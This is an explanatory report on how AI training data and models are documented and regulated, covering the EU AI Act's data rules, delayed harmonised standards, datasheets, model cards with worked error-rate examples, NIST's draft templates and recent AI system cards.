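In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and calls the amendment more cosmetic than real because it mainly allowed more time. The criticism of the amendment is largely right about the data requirements, since Article 10 is substantively unchanged apart from the wider permission to use sensitive data.

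### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn phrases like "sufficiently representative" into requirements an engineer can check. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the matching legal requirements, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

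The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Work on the dataset standard had begun late. *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, from the German standards body DIN, gives the start date as September 2024, seven months before the first deadline.

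That draft, prEN 18284, will define measures for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. A companion draft, prEN 18283, covers how to measure and treat bias in data and models. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the drafters aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development. Two older European documents deal with data quality and unwanted bias, but *Standardised bias?* notes that they are technical recommendations and specifications, not standards.

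To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its public enquiry goes well, and to deal with any comments in the next version. But the enquiry can itself be an obstacle. The quality management draft received 1,288 comments and failed to get enough votes in January 2026.

ETUC notes that the projects are confidential, so a patients' group, for example, cannot simply look up how the draft measures representativeness. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

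### A hiring tool trained in America and sold in Germany

Suppose an American company trains a tool to rank job applications, using 200,000 applications to employers in the United States and a record of who got an interview. In 2028 it starts selling the tool in Germany. Annex III covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, and the Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so the company has to comply with Article 10.

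The developer of a hiring tool would first have to define the tool's intended purpose, because this determines what the data should represent. If the tool ranks applicants for office jobs in Germany, the data should represent people who apply for such jobs there. Data that matched American applicants or the whole German population would not help, however close the match.

The company would then have to show that its data suits the German setting. Many Germans qualify through apprenticeships, which are much less common in the United States. German parents can take up to three years' leave for each child, so a model that has learned to treat long gaps in employment as a bad sign could reject many suitable mothers. The company could keep its American data, which may still teach the model what an accountant does, but it would almost certainly have to add German applications.

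It would need German test data too. To measure how often the tool wrongly rejects suitable applicants over 55, with the same expected error rate and margin of error as in the hospital example, it would again need about 385 such applicants. If they are 8% of all suitable applicants, a proportional test set would need about 4,800 suitable applicants. A set of 1,000 would include only 80 over 55, and the margin of error would be nearly 7 points. Article 10 does not specify an acceptable margin.

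More German data could introduce a new bias if the labels record recruiters' prejudices. The economist Doris Weichselbaumer sent German firms otherwise identical applications from fictional women and published the results in 2016. "Sandra Bauer" got a positive response to 18.8% of her applications. "Meryem Öztürk" got one to 13.5%, and to only 4.2% when she wore a headscarf in her photograph. A model trained on such decisions could learn to rank Bauer higher, however many applications from women of Turkish descent the training data included. The company would have to look for this bias, and could ask independent assessors to relabel a sample without seeing names or photographs.

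It is less clear whether the company could use real applicants' ethnicity. It could change only the name on each application and see whether the ranking changes, which requires no sensitive data. A regulator might therefore ask why the company needed to rely on Article 4a. But changing names would not reveal whether the tool misjudges real applicants of Turkish descent for other reasons, such as their foreign qualifications. The company would have to make that argument in its records.

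If it lacked data on some applicants, it could also narrow the intended purpose, for instance by excluding jobs that people usually enter through an apprenticeship. This would be honest and take little work, but it would not serve those applicants any better.

No outside body would check any of this before the sale, because providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance. The company would have to keep technical documentation that could later convince an authority that it complied, and it could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the company had launched the same tool in the EU in 2026, it could keep selling it to private employers without meeting Article 10.

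### Medicine

The most detailed guidance on health data is the STANDING Together recommendations, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* and *NEJM AI* in December 2024. A team led from Birmingham, England, coordinated the work. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and 194 of them voted on draft items over several rounds. The 29 recommendations are divided into separate parts for people who create datasets and people who use them.

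Dataset creators should explain in plain language who is in the data, who is missing and why, and how they assigned people to categories such as ethnicity. They should also report known biases and limitations. Users, such as companies developing a diagnostic model, should identify in advance the groups their product might harm or serve badly, then test its performance for each. These groups vary by product. Skin tone is an obvious choice for a skin cancer model, for example, while a chest X-ray model might need testing by age and scanner.

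The recommendations do not require a dataset to be representative. They are based on the premise that every dataset has limitations, and they count a failure to report any as a limitation in itself. This approach is realistic for hospitals, which can record only the patients they have. But a company could follow every recommendation and still sell a model that works badly for some patients, provided it reported the problem. The recommendations are voluntary and would have legal force only if a regulator adopted them.

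The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell most medical AI in the United States. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering them from design to monitoring after sale. The draft recommends that manufacturers explain how their training and test data compares with the device's intended patients, and report the device's performance for subgroups such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity. The FDA put the final version on its list of priorities for the 2026 fiscal year.

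Draft FDA guidance is not for implementation, and even final guidance does not bind manufacturers. Manufacturers still have good reason to follow final guidance, because FDA reviewers can ask for missing evidence before they clear a device. In December 2024, the agency finalised narrower guidance on how manufacturers can get planned updates to AI devices approved in advance.

### UNESCO and China

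UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, is broader and much less specific. It encourages governments to support open, trustworthy and diverse datasets, and annotation standards that separate data by gender and other traits. It sets no threshold or penalty, and governments decide how to follow it. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

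China has binding rules, though they use "diversity" in a different sense. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have applied to services offered to the public since August 2023. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, get consent for personal information where the law requires it, and work to improve the data's accuracy, objectivity and diversity. They must also take steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, occupation or health, including when they choose training data.

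Under a more detailed technical document from February 2024, developers should use several sources for each language and each type of data, and combine foreign sources with Chinese ones in reasonable proportions. They should not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes some political speech. A developer could meet the rule on using several sources with ten websites that all reflect the views of the same urban, educated people. The 5% limit could also remove viewpoints that a more varied dataset would include.

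### The change in US federal policy

In March 2024, the Biden White House told federal agencies to check whether AI systems that affected people's rights performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI. Three days later, he called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". New instructions in April still required agencies to test systems before use and to assess data quality and civil-rights effects, but dropped the separate duty to look for demographic disparities.

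In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. An order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed the day the plan was released, required agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order applies to federal purchases and does not specify what training data companies must use.

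Supporters of the order argue that developers sacrificed accuracy to promote a social agenda. Their best example is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced pictures of historical figures with the wrong race or sex. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to account for cases where this was clearly wrong. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, say the order will pressure companies to abandon work on reducing bias and will make models less accurate. They also object to the government deciding which views are neutral.

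The Gemini example is a fair criticism of changing a model's outputs without regard to the facts. It has little bearing on the make-up of training data, where variety need not reduce accuracy. The varied skin images that Daneshjou and colleagues added improved results on light skin as well as dark. The order does not forbid adding such images, but "ideological neutrality" is vague enough that a cautious supplier might avoid testing by race altogether.

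The two sides also disagree about disparate impact, the legal principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. He argued that the principle pushes employers to take race into account to avoid lawsuits, instead of treating applicants as individuals. In a December 2025 order, he also argued that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers.

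Supporters of the disparate impact principle reply that a hiring model has no intentions to examine, so its effects are often the only evidence of discrimination. This is a strong argument for measuring results by group, but a weaker one for requiring equal selection rates, because groups of applicants can differ in qualifications that matter for the job. Job applicants can still sue private employers over disparate impact, since Congress wrote the principle into employment law in 1991 and a president cannot repeal it by executive order.

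## What a datasheet asks dataset creators to disclose

A datasheet is a list of questions meant to get details about a dataset written down while the people who know them are still around. For example, nobody can work out from a folder of recordings how the speakers were recruited or what they agreed to. A company that has to show where its data came from, as Article 10 will require, often depends on what someone else wrote down.

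The final version, which Gebru and colleagues published in December 2021, has 50 questions in seven parts. Creators can skip questions that do not apply and adapt the rest. Gebru and colleagues revised the form after trying earlier versions with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were in a separate part, so the final version spreads them across the other parts. On lawyers' advice, it also asks for facts relevant to legal compliance rather than whether the dataset complies.

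More than half of the questions are about composition (what is in the dataset) and collection. The table gives examples from the other five parts.

| Part | Some of its questions | What the answers can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did you create the dataset? Who paid for it? | Use for a task the data does not suit; a funder's influence on what went in |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did you remove or change? Did you keep the raw data? | Cleaning that destroyed something a later user needs, such as the order of words |
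| Uses | Could anything about the data lead to unfair treatment of a group? What should nobody use it for? | A model that works badly for people the data leaves out |
| Distribution | What licence applies? Does anyone else hold rights in the data? | Users who break copyright or a contract without knowing it |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how will users find out? Did you promise to delete the data after some time? | Teams that keep training on wrong labels or on data that should be gone |

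### Who is in the data

Some composition questions are about defects, such as duplicates, missing values and links to web pages that may disappear. Others are about representation. Creators state whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and, if so, whether it represents that set and how they checked. If it doesn't, they explain why, for example because they wanted more variety.

A datasheet makes creators name the target their data should represent, which many papers that call their data "representative" fail to do. But that target is the set the data came from, which may differ from the people a model will serve. A random sample of a website's photographs represents the website even if hardly any of its users live in Africa. Creators have to consider this mismatch only in the section on uses.

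Gebru and colleagues also ask creators of datasets that relate to people to report which subpopulations the dataset identifies, how they identified them, and how the data is distributed among them. They count any text that people wrote as relating to people. The method matters because programs that guess people's traits are least reliable for small groups. Users can tell from the distribution when a group is too small for a trustworthy error rate.

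A creator can answer all these questions truthfully and still leave out what a reader most needs. The question about subpopulations does not explicitly cover combinations of traits, so a set of 1,000 faces described as having 500 women and 500 darker-skinned people could contain from 0 to 500 darker-skinned women. Creators who recorded no traits can reply that the dataset identifies no subpopulations. They may prefer that answer because the next questions are about whether anyone could identify individuals and whether the data is sensitive, and every recorded trait makes those questions harder to answer comfortably.

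### Pay and consent

In the collection part, creators explain whether they observed each piece of data directly, got it from the person concerned, or inferred it. They describe the sampling method, the dates and any ethical review. For data about people, they say whether they notified those people and got their consent, and they reproduce the exact wording of the notice and the consent form. They also state whether people can withdraw consent, and whether anyone has analysed how the dataset might affect them.

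For IBM's Diversity in Faces, honest answers would have shown at once that IBM had not asked the people in the photographs.

The question about pay covers everyone involved in collecting the data, such as students, crowdworkers or contractors. Pay can affect who takes part and what they submit, as Sony suspected happened in its own data collection. But a team could read the question as covering only its own staff. A datasheet for Google's face scans in Atlanta might have given the agency workers' wages and left out the $5 gift cards. It would have included the text of the consent form, but probably not the workers' alleged description of the scan as a "selfie game".

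A datasheet can also leave out the annotators. The labelling questions cover what the creators did to the data and whether their software is available, but not who chose the labels or how much those people were paid.

### Reading the questions before collecting anything

Dataset creators are supposed to read the questions on composition and collection before they collect any data, and answer them after collection. They should read the preprocessing questions before they start cleaning or labelling, and answer the distribution and maintenance questions before they share the dataset. A draft from January 2020 recommended reading all the questions before collecting any data.

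Because of this order, a datasheet could change what goes into a dataset. A team that has to report the age distribution of its speakers may check in advance whom its recruiting method will reach. It may also ask for consent while the speakers are present, since consent is often impossible to get two years later.

A program can count records and find duplicates in seconds, but Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because nobody would then have to think about why the records are there. Writing the answers by hand takes time, and they acknowledge that organisations will have to change their incentives to allow for it.

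Readers can't tell from a finished datasheet when its creators first read the questions, because a form filled in entirely on the last day will look much the same. A datasheet also isn't proof of anything, as the 2020 draft points out, because nobody has to check the answers.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a city wants a speech recogniser for its benefits helpline and hires a contractor to record people speaking. The contractor has $10,000 and plans to recruit 500 people through a crowdwork app, at $20 each.

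Suppose the contractor carries out this plan and fills in a datasheet at the end. The middle column shows poor answers. The last column shows what the contractor might write if it had read the questions before recruiting anyone.

| Question | Answered badly | Answered well |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you create the dataset? | To advance speech recognition. | To train a recogniser for the city's benefits helpline. The city paid for it. |
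| Is the sample representative, and how did you check? | Yes. It includes a diverse range of speakers. | Our target is last year's callers. By the city's records, 30% were over 65, as are 94 of our 312 speakers. We did not try to match callers' first languages. |
| Which subpopulations does it identify? | Men and women. | Speakers stated their own age and sex. There are 55 women and 39 men over 65, and 110 women and 108 men aged 65 or under. |
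| Who collected the data, and for what pay? | Crowdworkers, at market rates. | 218 people recorded themselves after signing up through an app. Our staff helped the other 94 at clinics and social clubs. Every speaker got $15 for half an hour. |
| Did people consent, and can they withdraw? | All users accepted the app's terms. | Each speaker signed the attached form, which covers speech recognition only. We remove withdrawn recordings from the next version. |
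| What did you remove? | Low-quality recordings. | Recordings with no speech in them. We kept noisy ones because callers are often in noisy places. |
| What should nobody use it for? | Nothing we know of. | Recognising who is speaking, or serving children, whom we did not record. |
| How will you share it? | On request. | With the city and its suppliers, under a licence that forbids voice cloning. |
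| Who maintains it? | The project team. | The helpline office, which lists corrections on its website and will delete the recordings after five years. |

Every bad answer could be literally true except perhaps the claim to be representative, and even that is too vague to disprove.

The question about representativeness changes the recruiting plan. To answer it, the contractor has to name a target population and compare its speakers with that population. It finds that 30% of the callers are over 65, compared with only 3% of the app's users, so the original plan would produce about 15 speakers over 65 out of 500.

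Recruiting older people at clinics and clubs costs $60 per person, because staff have to travel and help with the recording. For the same $10,000, the contractor can record 218 younger people through the app and 94 older people in person. That makes 312 speakers, 30% of whom are over 65.

The new plan includes 267 fewer younger speakers, so the recogniser might do slightly worse for that group. The contractor would also have to test whether 94 older speakers are enough. But discovering the problem after making the original 500 recordings would have been much more expensive. The contractor would then have needed 193 more older speakers to raise their share to 30%, at a cost of $11,580.

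Answering the question about recording equipment would probably change the plan too. The app records through a smartphone's microphone, but the helpline receives lower-quality phone audio, so the contractor could ask speakers to call a test number instead.

Reading these questions does not guarantee that dataset creators will act on them. A contractor paid for each speaker it records might read the same questions, notice that the app has few older users, and continue collecting data the same way. If it then honestly reported the 15 older speakers, the city could at least refuse to use the recogniser for older callers, or pay for more recordings.

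### BookCorpus, seven years late

Most datasets in wide use are older than the datasheet, and their creators have moved on to other work. In 2021, Bandy and Vincent filled in a datasheet for one of them, BookCorpus, in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning*. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT had downloaded this collection of free ebooks from the self-publishing site Smashwords by 2014 and used it to match sentences in books with dialogue in films. BookCorpus later became training data for Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models, although its creators had described it in only a short paragraph and six summary statistics.

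Those statistics included a count of 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different ones. Of these, 2,930 appeared more than once, and six appeared five times. Another 98 files were empty. The creators had chosen books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter than that, which suggests that the download cut many of them off.

The dataset also had legal problems. A sentence forbidding anyone to redistribute the book appeared 111 times, and many authors had licensed their books only for the reader's personal enjoyment. One Smashwords author said of the dataset that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

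The selection of books was also skewed, with far more romance than in a later version of the collection. Bandy and Vincent say there is no correct share of romance novels. The skew might help a model that suggests plots to romance writers, but it would not help one that answers medical questions.

Anyone with the files could have discovered all this in 2014, but Bandy and Vincent could no longer establish who had collected the books, what the collectors were paid, or when they did the work. They found no mention of an ethical review. They also could not report the writers' age, sex or nationality, because the dataset did not identify them.

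Writing a datasheet late therefore works well for finding errors in the files but poorly for finding out how people were treated or who is represented. It can still be worth doing. Other teams were building new versions of BookCorpus, and the datasheet could help them avoid the same mistakes, though it could not affect models already trained on the duplicates. The files were also hard to get because the creators had stopped offering the dataset. Bandy and Vincent could download the original only through a security flaw in the project's website, which they reported.

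### What the alternatives add

**Data statements** describe language datasets, much as medical and social research describes its participants. The original form has nine elements, including the variety of language, the speakers' demographics and the annotators' demographics. For the invented helpline, a data statement would have prompted the contractor to report which dialects its speakers use, which no datasheet question directly covers. Papers that use an existing dataset can include a short version, so that readers see this information alongside the results.

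In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe revising the form through an online workshop in May 2020, where 38 practitioners from 16 countries wrote statements for 29 datasets and reviewed one another's work. They then compared the revised form with the datasheet to find gaps. They also mention that people cataloguing datasets have used data statements to look for gaps in existing collections. This is a small step toward the future Bender and Friedman imagined, in which funders use the statements to find neglected languages.

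**Dataset nutrition labels** are short and standardized so that even non-experts can compare datasets quickly. Software produces some of the content, so a label could have revealed BookCorpus's duplicates with little effort, but software cannot determine whether anyone consented. Holland and colleagues' prototype also compared a dataset with outside sources such as census figures, which can show whom the dataset leaves out. A later version added intended uses and some questions from the datasheet, so the two approaches are now more similar.

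**Data Cards** are Google's attempt to make documentation that people will read. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) reports on two years of work with 12 teams, which produced 22 cards. The standard template covers 31 aspects of a dataset, and each row begins with a summary on the left and adds detail to the right.

The research behind the template supports the complaint that documentation is often useless. Pushkarna and colleagues gathered 30 of the company's experts from 16 teams. None could name an example of excellent documentation, but they quickly came up with terrible examples. Readers also found transparency documents hard to understand. The cards are therefore written for anyone who has to make a decision about a dataset, including reviewers who will never use it. They also leave room for creators to state what they don't know about the dataset, which readers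 considered as important as the known facts.

Like Gebru and colleagues, the Google team wants people to write the card while they build the dataset. The team reports that writing the card led some creators to look into why so many values in their data were "unknown". This is encouraging, but the people reporting it also designed the cards and helped the teams complete them.

**CrowdWorkSheets**, which Díaz and colleagues at Google proposed in 2022, add detail about annotators that datasheets lack. They contain questions about how subjective the task is, whom the creators chose as annotators and why, what the annotators earned, and what happened when they disagreed. They also encourage creators to consider releasing each annotator's label instead of only the majority's. Individual labels would let later users check whether a small group of annotators consistently disagreed with the rest,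 which majority voting hides.

### A draft standard

With so many templates, a company that wants to compare datasets may find that each creator answered different questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to solve this with a "zero draft", a preliminary text that it will offer to the organisations that write international standards. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), published in September of that year, proposed six fields for a dataset:

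- identifying details
- intended use
- usage rights
- composition and provenance
- evaluation
- maintenance

It recommended that organisations complete all six. An appendix divided them into smaller fields, such as sampling procedure and consent.

A full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026. It added a seventh field, on governance, but made everything in the template optional except the identifying details. A company could publish a document that identifies the dataset but includes nothing about who is in it, and truthfully claim that the document conforms to the basic template.

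The draft also has a stricter version, called the default profile. If a dataset has a defined purpose, its creators must explain how they checked that it suits that purpose, including whether the distribution of the data is adequate. This is close to what the invented contractor had to work out. But describing the sampling method is optional, and describing consent is recommended only if the type of collection would require informed consent. The profile has no specific field for subpopulations or workers' pay, the two subjects on which the datasheet can be most revealing.

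One reason for this caution is that the standard would be voluntary, so a long list of mandatory questions might put companies off. Another is that it has to suit datasets of galaxies as well as faces. Anyone can write a stricter profile for a particular field, so a group of hospitals could make age, sex and ethnicity mandatory for patient data. But this only works if someone writes that profile and companies choose it over an easier one.

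The draft gives largely the same advice on timing as Gebru and colleagues. It recommends starting documentation at the design stage, and gives the example of an organisation that realises, while compiling information, that it should remove more identifying details from its data. It supports automation more than they do, calling for every document to have a version that software can read and partly fill in.

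The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole AI systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The July draft still covers only datasets and models, on the grounds that practices for documenting systems are less mature. NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 and plans to submit a final version to the American committee that works on international AI standards.

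*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) suggests keeping NIST's templates current by regularly comparing them with the headings and words that developers use on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and datasets. This would help the templates cover new techniques, but it would be a poor way to decide what developers ought to disclose, because a subject that nearly all of them avoid would look unimportant.

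### What a form leaves out

The sociologist Milagros Miceli has spent years interviewing people who are paid to collect and label data. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, she describes young people who label data in the slums of Buenos Aires and Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who label satellite images for drones. She and her colleagues argue in several papers that standard forms miss the power relations that shape a dataset.

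Their argument starts from how outsourced data work is organised. A client chooses the categories and writes the instructions, and the workers have to apply them. Suppose a client wants faces sorted into four racial groups. A worker may think a face fits none of them, but if she leaves it blank, she risks having her work rejected and losing the pay. The datasheet will list four groups and report that annotators nearly always agreed. A reader will take the agreement as a sign of accurate labels, when it may only show that the workers followed instructions.

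The client usually writes the datasheet too. It can describe its own decisions, but it may not know what confused the workers, and it has little reason to report their objections. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2022), Miceli, Posada and Yang argue that calling such problems "bias" makes them sound like flaws in the data that a technician could fix, and draws attention away from who gave the orders.

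Forms can include better questions. The datasheet already covers funding and pay, and CrowdWorkSheets go further. A creator could also report whether workers were able to reject a category and how often they did. These additions would help, but the same people would still write the answers. In the Atlanta case, the contractor accused of misleading people would presumably have written the account of how it got their consent.

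Another reply is that most readers need something short. A hospital choosing between three datasets cannot interview annotators in Bulgaria, and long accounts of working conditions at each supplier would be hard to compare. This is a good reason to keep standard forms, but not to rely on them alone.

In *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli and her colleagues propose documenting how people produce the data as well as the finished dataset, and designing the documents around the workers' needs. They worked with data workers at two companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, through 33 interviews and five design workshops. In the example of the four racial groups, with a shared document, the worker could question the categories while the client still had time to change them, much as creators who read a datasheet early can change their recruiting plan.

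A worker who depends on the client for her next contract may not want to criticise its instructions in a document the client will read. She could criticise them more safely if someone outside both companies collected comments anonymously, but neither the datasheet nor NIST's draft provides for this.

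## What a model card reports

A datasheet describes a dataset, but a company choosing a trained model also needs to know how well the model works, and for whom. Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to give this information in one or two pages, and suggested publishing it alongside datasheets for the model's data. The table lists the nine parts of their template, with entries from one of the paper's two example cards, for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

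| Part | What developers report | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model and when, its version, type and licence, and a contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018; a neural network |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles, or describing pictures to blind people; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that might affect performance, and which of them the developers tested | Skin type, camera, lighting and others may matter; tested gender and age only |
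| Metrics | Measures of performance, cut-off scores and uncertainty | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Which datasets, why the developers chose them, and how they prepared them | The test portion of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same details if possible | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations | Error rates by gender, by age and by both |
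| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, and steps to reduce them | The people in the pictures are public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, and advice to users | No results by race or skin type; only two genders |

The core of the card is disaggregated evaluation, which reports the model's performance separately for groups defined by single traits and by combinations of traits. A breakdown by single traits alone can miss a serious problem. Suppose the detector's error rate is 2% for older women and for younger men, but 18% for younger women and for older men. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 10% for women, for men, for older people and for younger people.

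Mitchell and colleagues compare this to a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company employed many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in its factories.

Developers also have to choose which errors to count, and the choice depends on who is harmed by them. The operators of a surveillance system may care most about how often it misses someone, while the people it watches care more about how often it picks out the wrong person. Mitchell and colleagues recommend publishing both error rates and explaining which one the developers prioritised.

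The template requires much less detail about training data. Ideally, developers describe it in as much detail as the evaluation data. If the data is private, Mitchell and colleagues accept basic details about how it is distributed over groups, plus anything else that would help readers guess the model's biases. Their other example card, for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, doesn't meet even this standard. It describes the training data as proprietary comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times* but doesn't give their distribution over groups.

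### Errors on older men

CelebA has about 200,000 photographs. Annotators sorted the faces into male or female and young or old by appearance, which gives four combinations. The smile detector gives each face a score, and the developers counted anything above 0.5 as a smile. They then calculated four error rates:

- **False positive rate:** the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling.
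- **False negative rate:** the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling.
- **False discovery rate:** the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong.
- **False omission rate:** the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

All four were between 4% and 14% overall, but they varied by group. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for anyone else, so many of the older men the model labelled as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed a larger share of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might not suit diverse users, and that further training on pictures of older men might make the results more even.

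More pictures might not help, however, because the false discovery rate also depends on how often the people in a group smile. Suppose 30 of 100 older men and 60 of 100 younger women are smiling, and the model gets 10% of the smiling faces and 10% of the unsmiling faces wrong in both groups. It will label 34 of the older men as smiling, 7 of them wrongly, which is a false discovery rate of 21%. It will label 58 of the younger women as smiling, 4 of them wrongly, a rate of 7%. The rate for older men is three times as high, even though the model is equally accurate for both groups. A developer who looked only at this rate might pay for photographs that the model doesn't need, so it helps that the card includes all four error rates.

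The card also recommends the detector particularly for younger audiences. In CelebA, "young" means that a celebrity looked young to an annotator, so the results are poor evidence of how well the detector would work on children.

### What 20 test pictures can establish

Suppose the evaluation data includes 20 pictures of older men and the model gets 2 of them wrong. The best estimate of its error rate on such pictures is 10%. But a model with a true error rate of 5% would make exactly 2 mistakes in about 19% of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 20% would do so in about 14%.

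A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If p is the observed error rate, n is the number of pictures and z is 1.96, a common formula for the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This is the Wilson interval, which suits small samples. (The simpler formula behind the hospital's margins of error would give a lower limit of −3% here, which is impossible.) For 2 errors in 20 pictures, it runs from about 3% to 30%. It narrows slowly as the number of pictures grows:

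| Test pictures | Errors | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 200 | 20 | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.3% to 12.0% |

Suppose the model also gets 49 of 980 pictures of other people wrong, an error rate of 5% with an interval from 3.8% to 6.5%. The measured rate for older men is twice as high, but with 20 pictures their true rate could be lower than everyone else's or several times higher. With 200 pictures and the same 10% error rate, the two intervals would no longer overlap, but the gap between them would be small. A perfect score on 20 pictures would also be weak evidence of a low error rate, because the interval for no errors goes up to 16%.

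If a developer publishes 95% confidence intervals for 20 separate subgroups, the chance that at least one interval misses its subgroup's true rate is about 64%. A single surprising result is therefore a reason to collect more test pictures before changing the model.

A model card can reveal a gap in performance between groups only if the evaluation data is varied, which gives developers a reason to collect more varied test data. A developer who wants to report a useful error rate for older men with dark skin needs a few hundred reliably labeled pictures of them. Sony paid roughly $30 per usable picture for FHIBE. At that rate, going from 20 pictures to 200 would cost about $5,400, plus fixed costs. The training data changes only if the results reveal a gap and the developer decides to close it.

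Developers can also avoid the expense by admitting that they didn't test something. The smile detector's developers listed race and skin type among the factors that might matter, but no public dataset of smiling faces had those labels, so they left both out and noted the omission under caveats. This is honest and lets buyers ask for more tests, but it doesn't improve the data.

Another way to fill small subgroups is to write the test examples. For the toxicity classifier, the developers put words for different groups into the same template sentences, so that every group had both toxic and harmless examples. Version 1 did badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed much more evenly across groups. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the classifier, had described in 2018 how to remedy the problem by adding harmless Wikipedia text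 containing such words to the training data. Breaking down the results by group thus helped identify a gap in the data that the developers could easily fill. But templates cover only a small set of very specific comments, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, so even a precise result from thousands of examples may not hold for other kinds of comments.

### From two pages to 212

The original template works best for a model with one task. A large language model can write code, translate letters and answer medical questions, so it has no single error rate to break down by group. For these models, OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which are longer reports mostly about capabilities and safety tests. Google still calls its shorter documents model cards and publishes fuller safety findings separately.

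The table compares the original template with three documents from August and September 2026.

| | Training data | Results for particular groups | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | As much detail as for the test data, or at least the distribution over groups | Error rates by trait and by combination | Performance on the intended use |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Broad types of source, cleaning methods and web-crawling rules | Average scores across languages; a test for stereotypes | Dangerous capabilities, misbehaviour, model welfare, general ability |
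| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | One sentence | Safety tests for users under 18 | Hacking ability, resistance to misuse, misbehaviour, monitoring |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | A reference to the previous model's card | One safety score across several languages | Benchmark scores, dangerous capabilities |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers a single model that the company releases with two levels of safeguards, and is 212 pages long. About 49 pages concern alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and 27 concern the model's own welfare. The training data gets less than a page. Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also promises fair pay for the people who rate the model's answers, but gives no figures. (The model's successor has a system card of its own, according to Anthropic's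 *Claude Fable 5.2*.)

Anthropic acknowledges that the model's output quality varies by language, but its section on languages reports only averages. On a general knowledge test in 42 languages, the average was 94.0%. If the model scored 95% in 39 of them and 81% in Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, the average would still be 94.0%. The average for a second test, in English and ten Indian languages, could hide similar gaps.

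The section on bias reports results from a set of questions about stereotypes, such as which of two book club organisers, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful. When the text didn't give the answer, the model was supposed to say that nobody could tell, and it did so for 100% of such questions. When the text did give the answer, the model was right 89.9% of the time and leaned very little toward or away from stereotypes. But Anthropic gives one bias score for age, race, gender and other traits together, so opposite biases could cancel out. The test also covers only bias about the people in the questions, so a model could get a perfect score and still give worse medical advice to users who write in a regional dialect.

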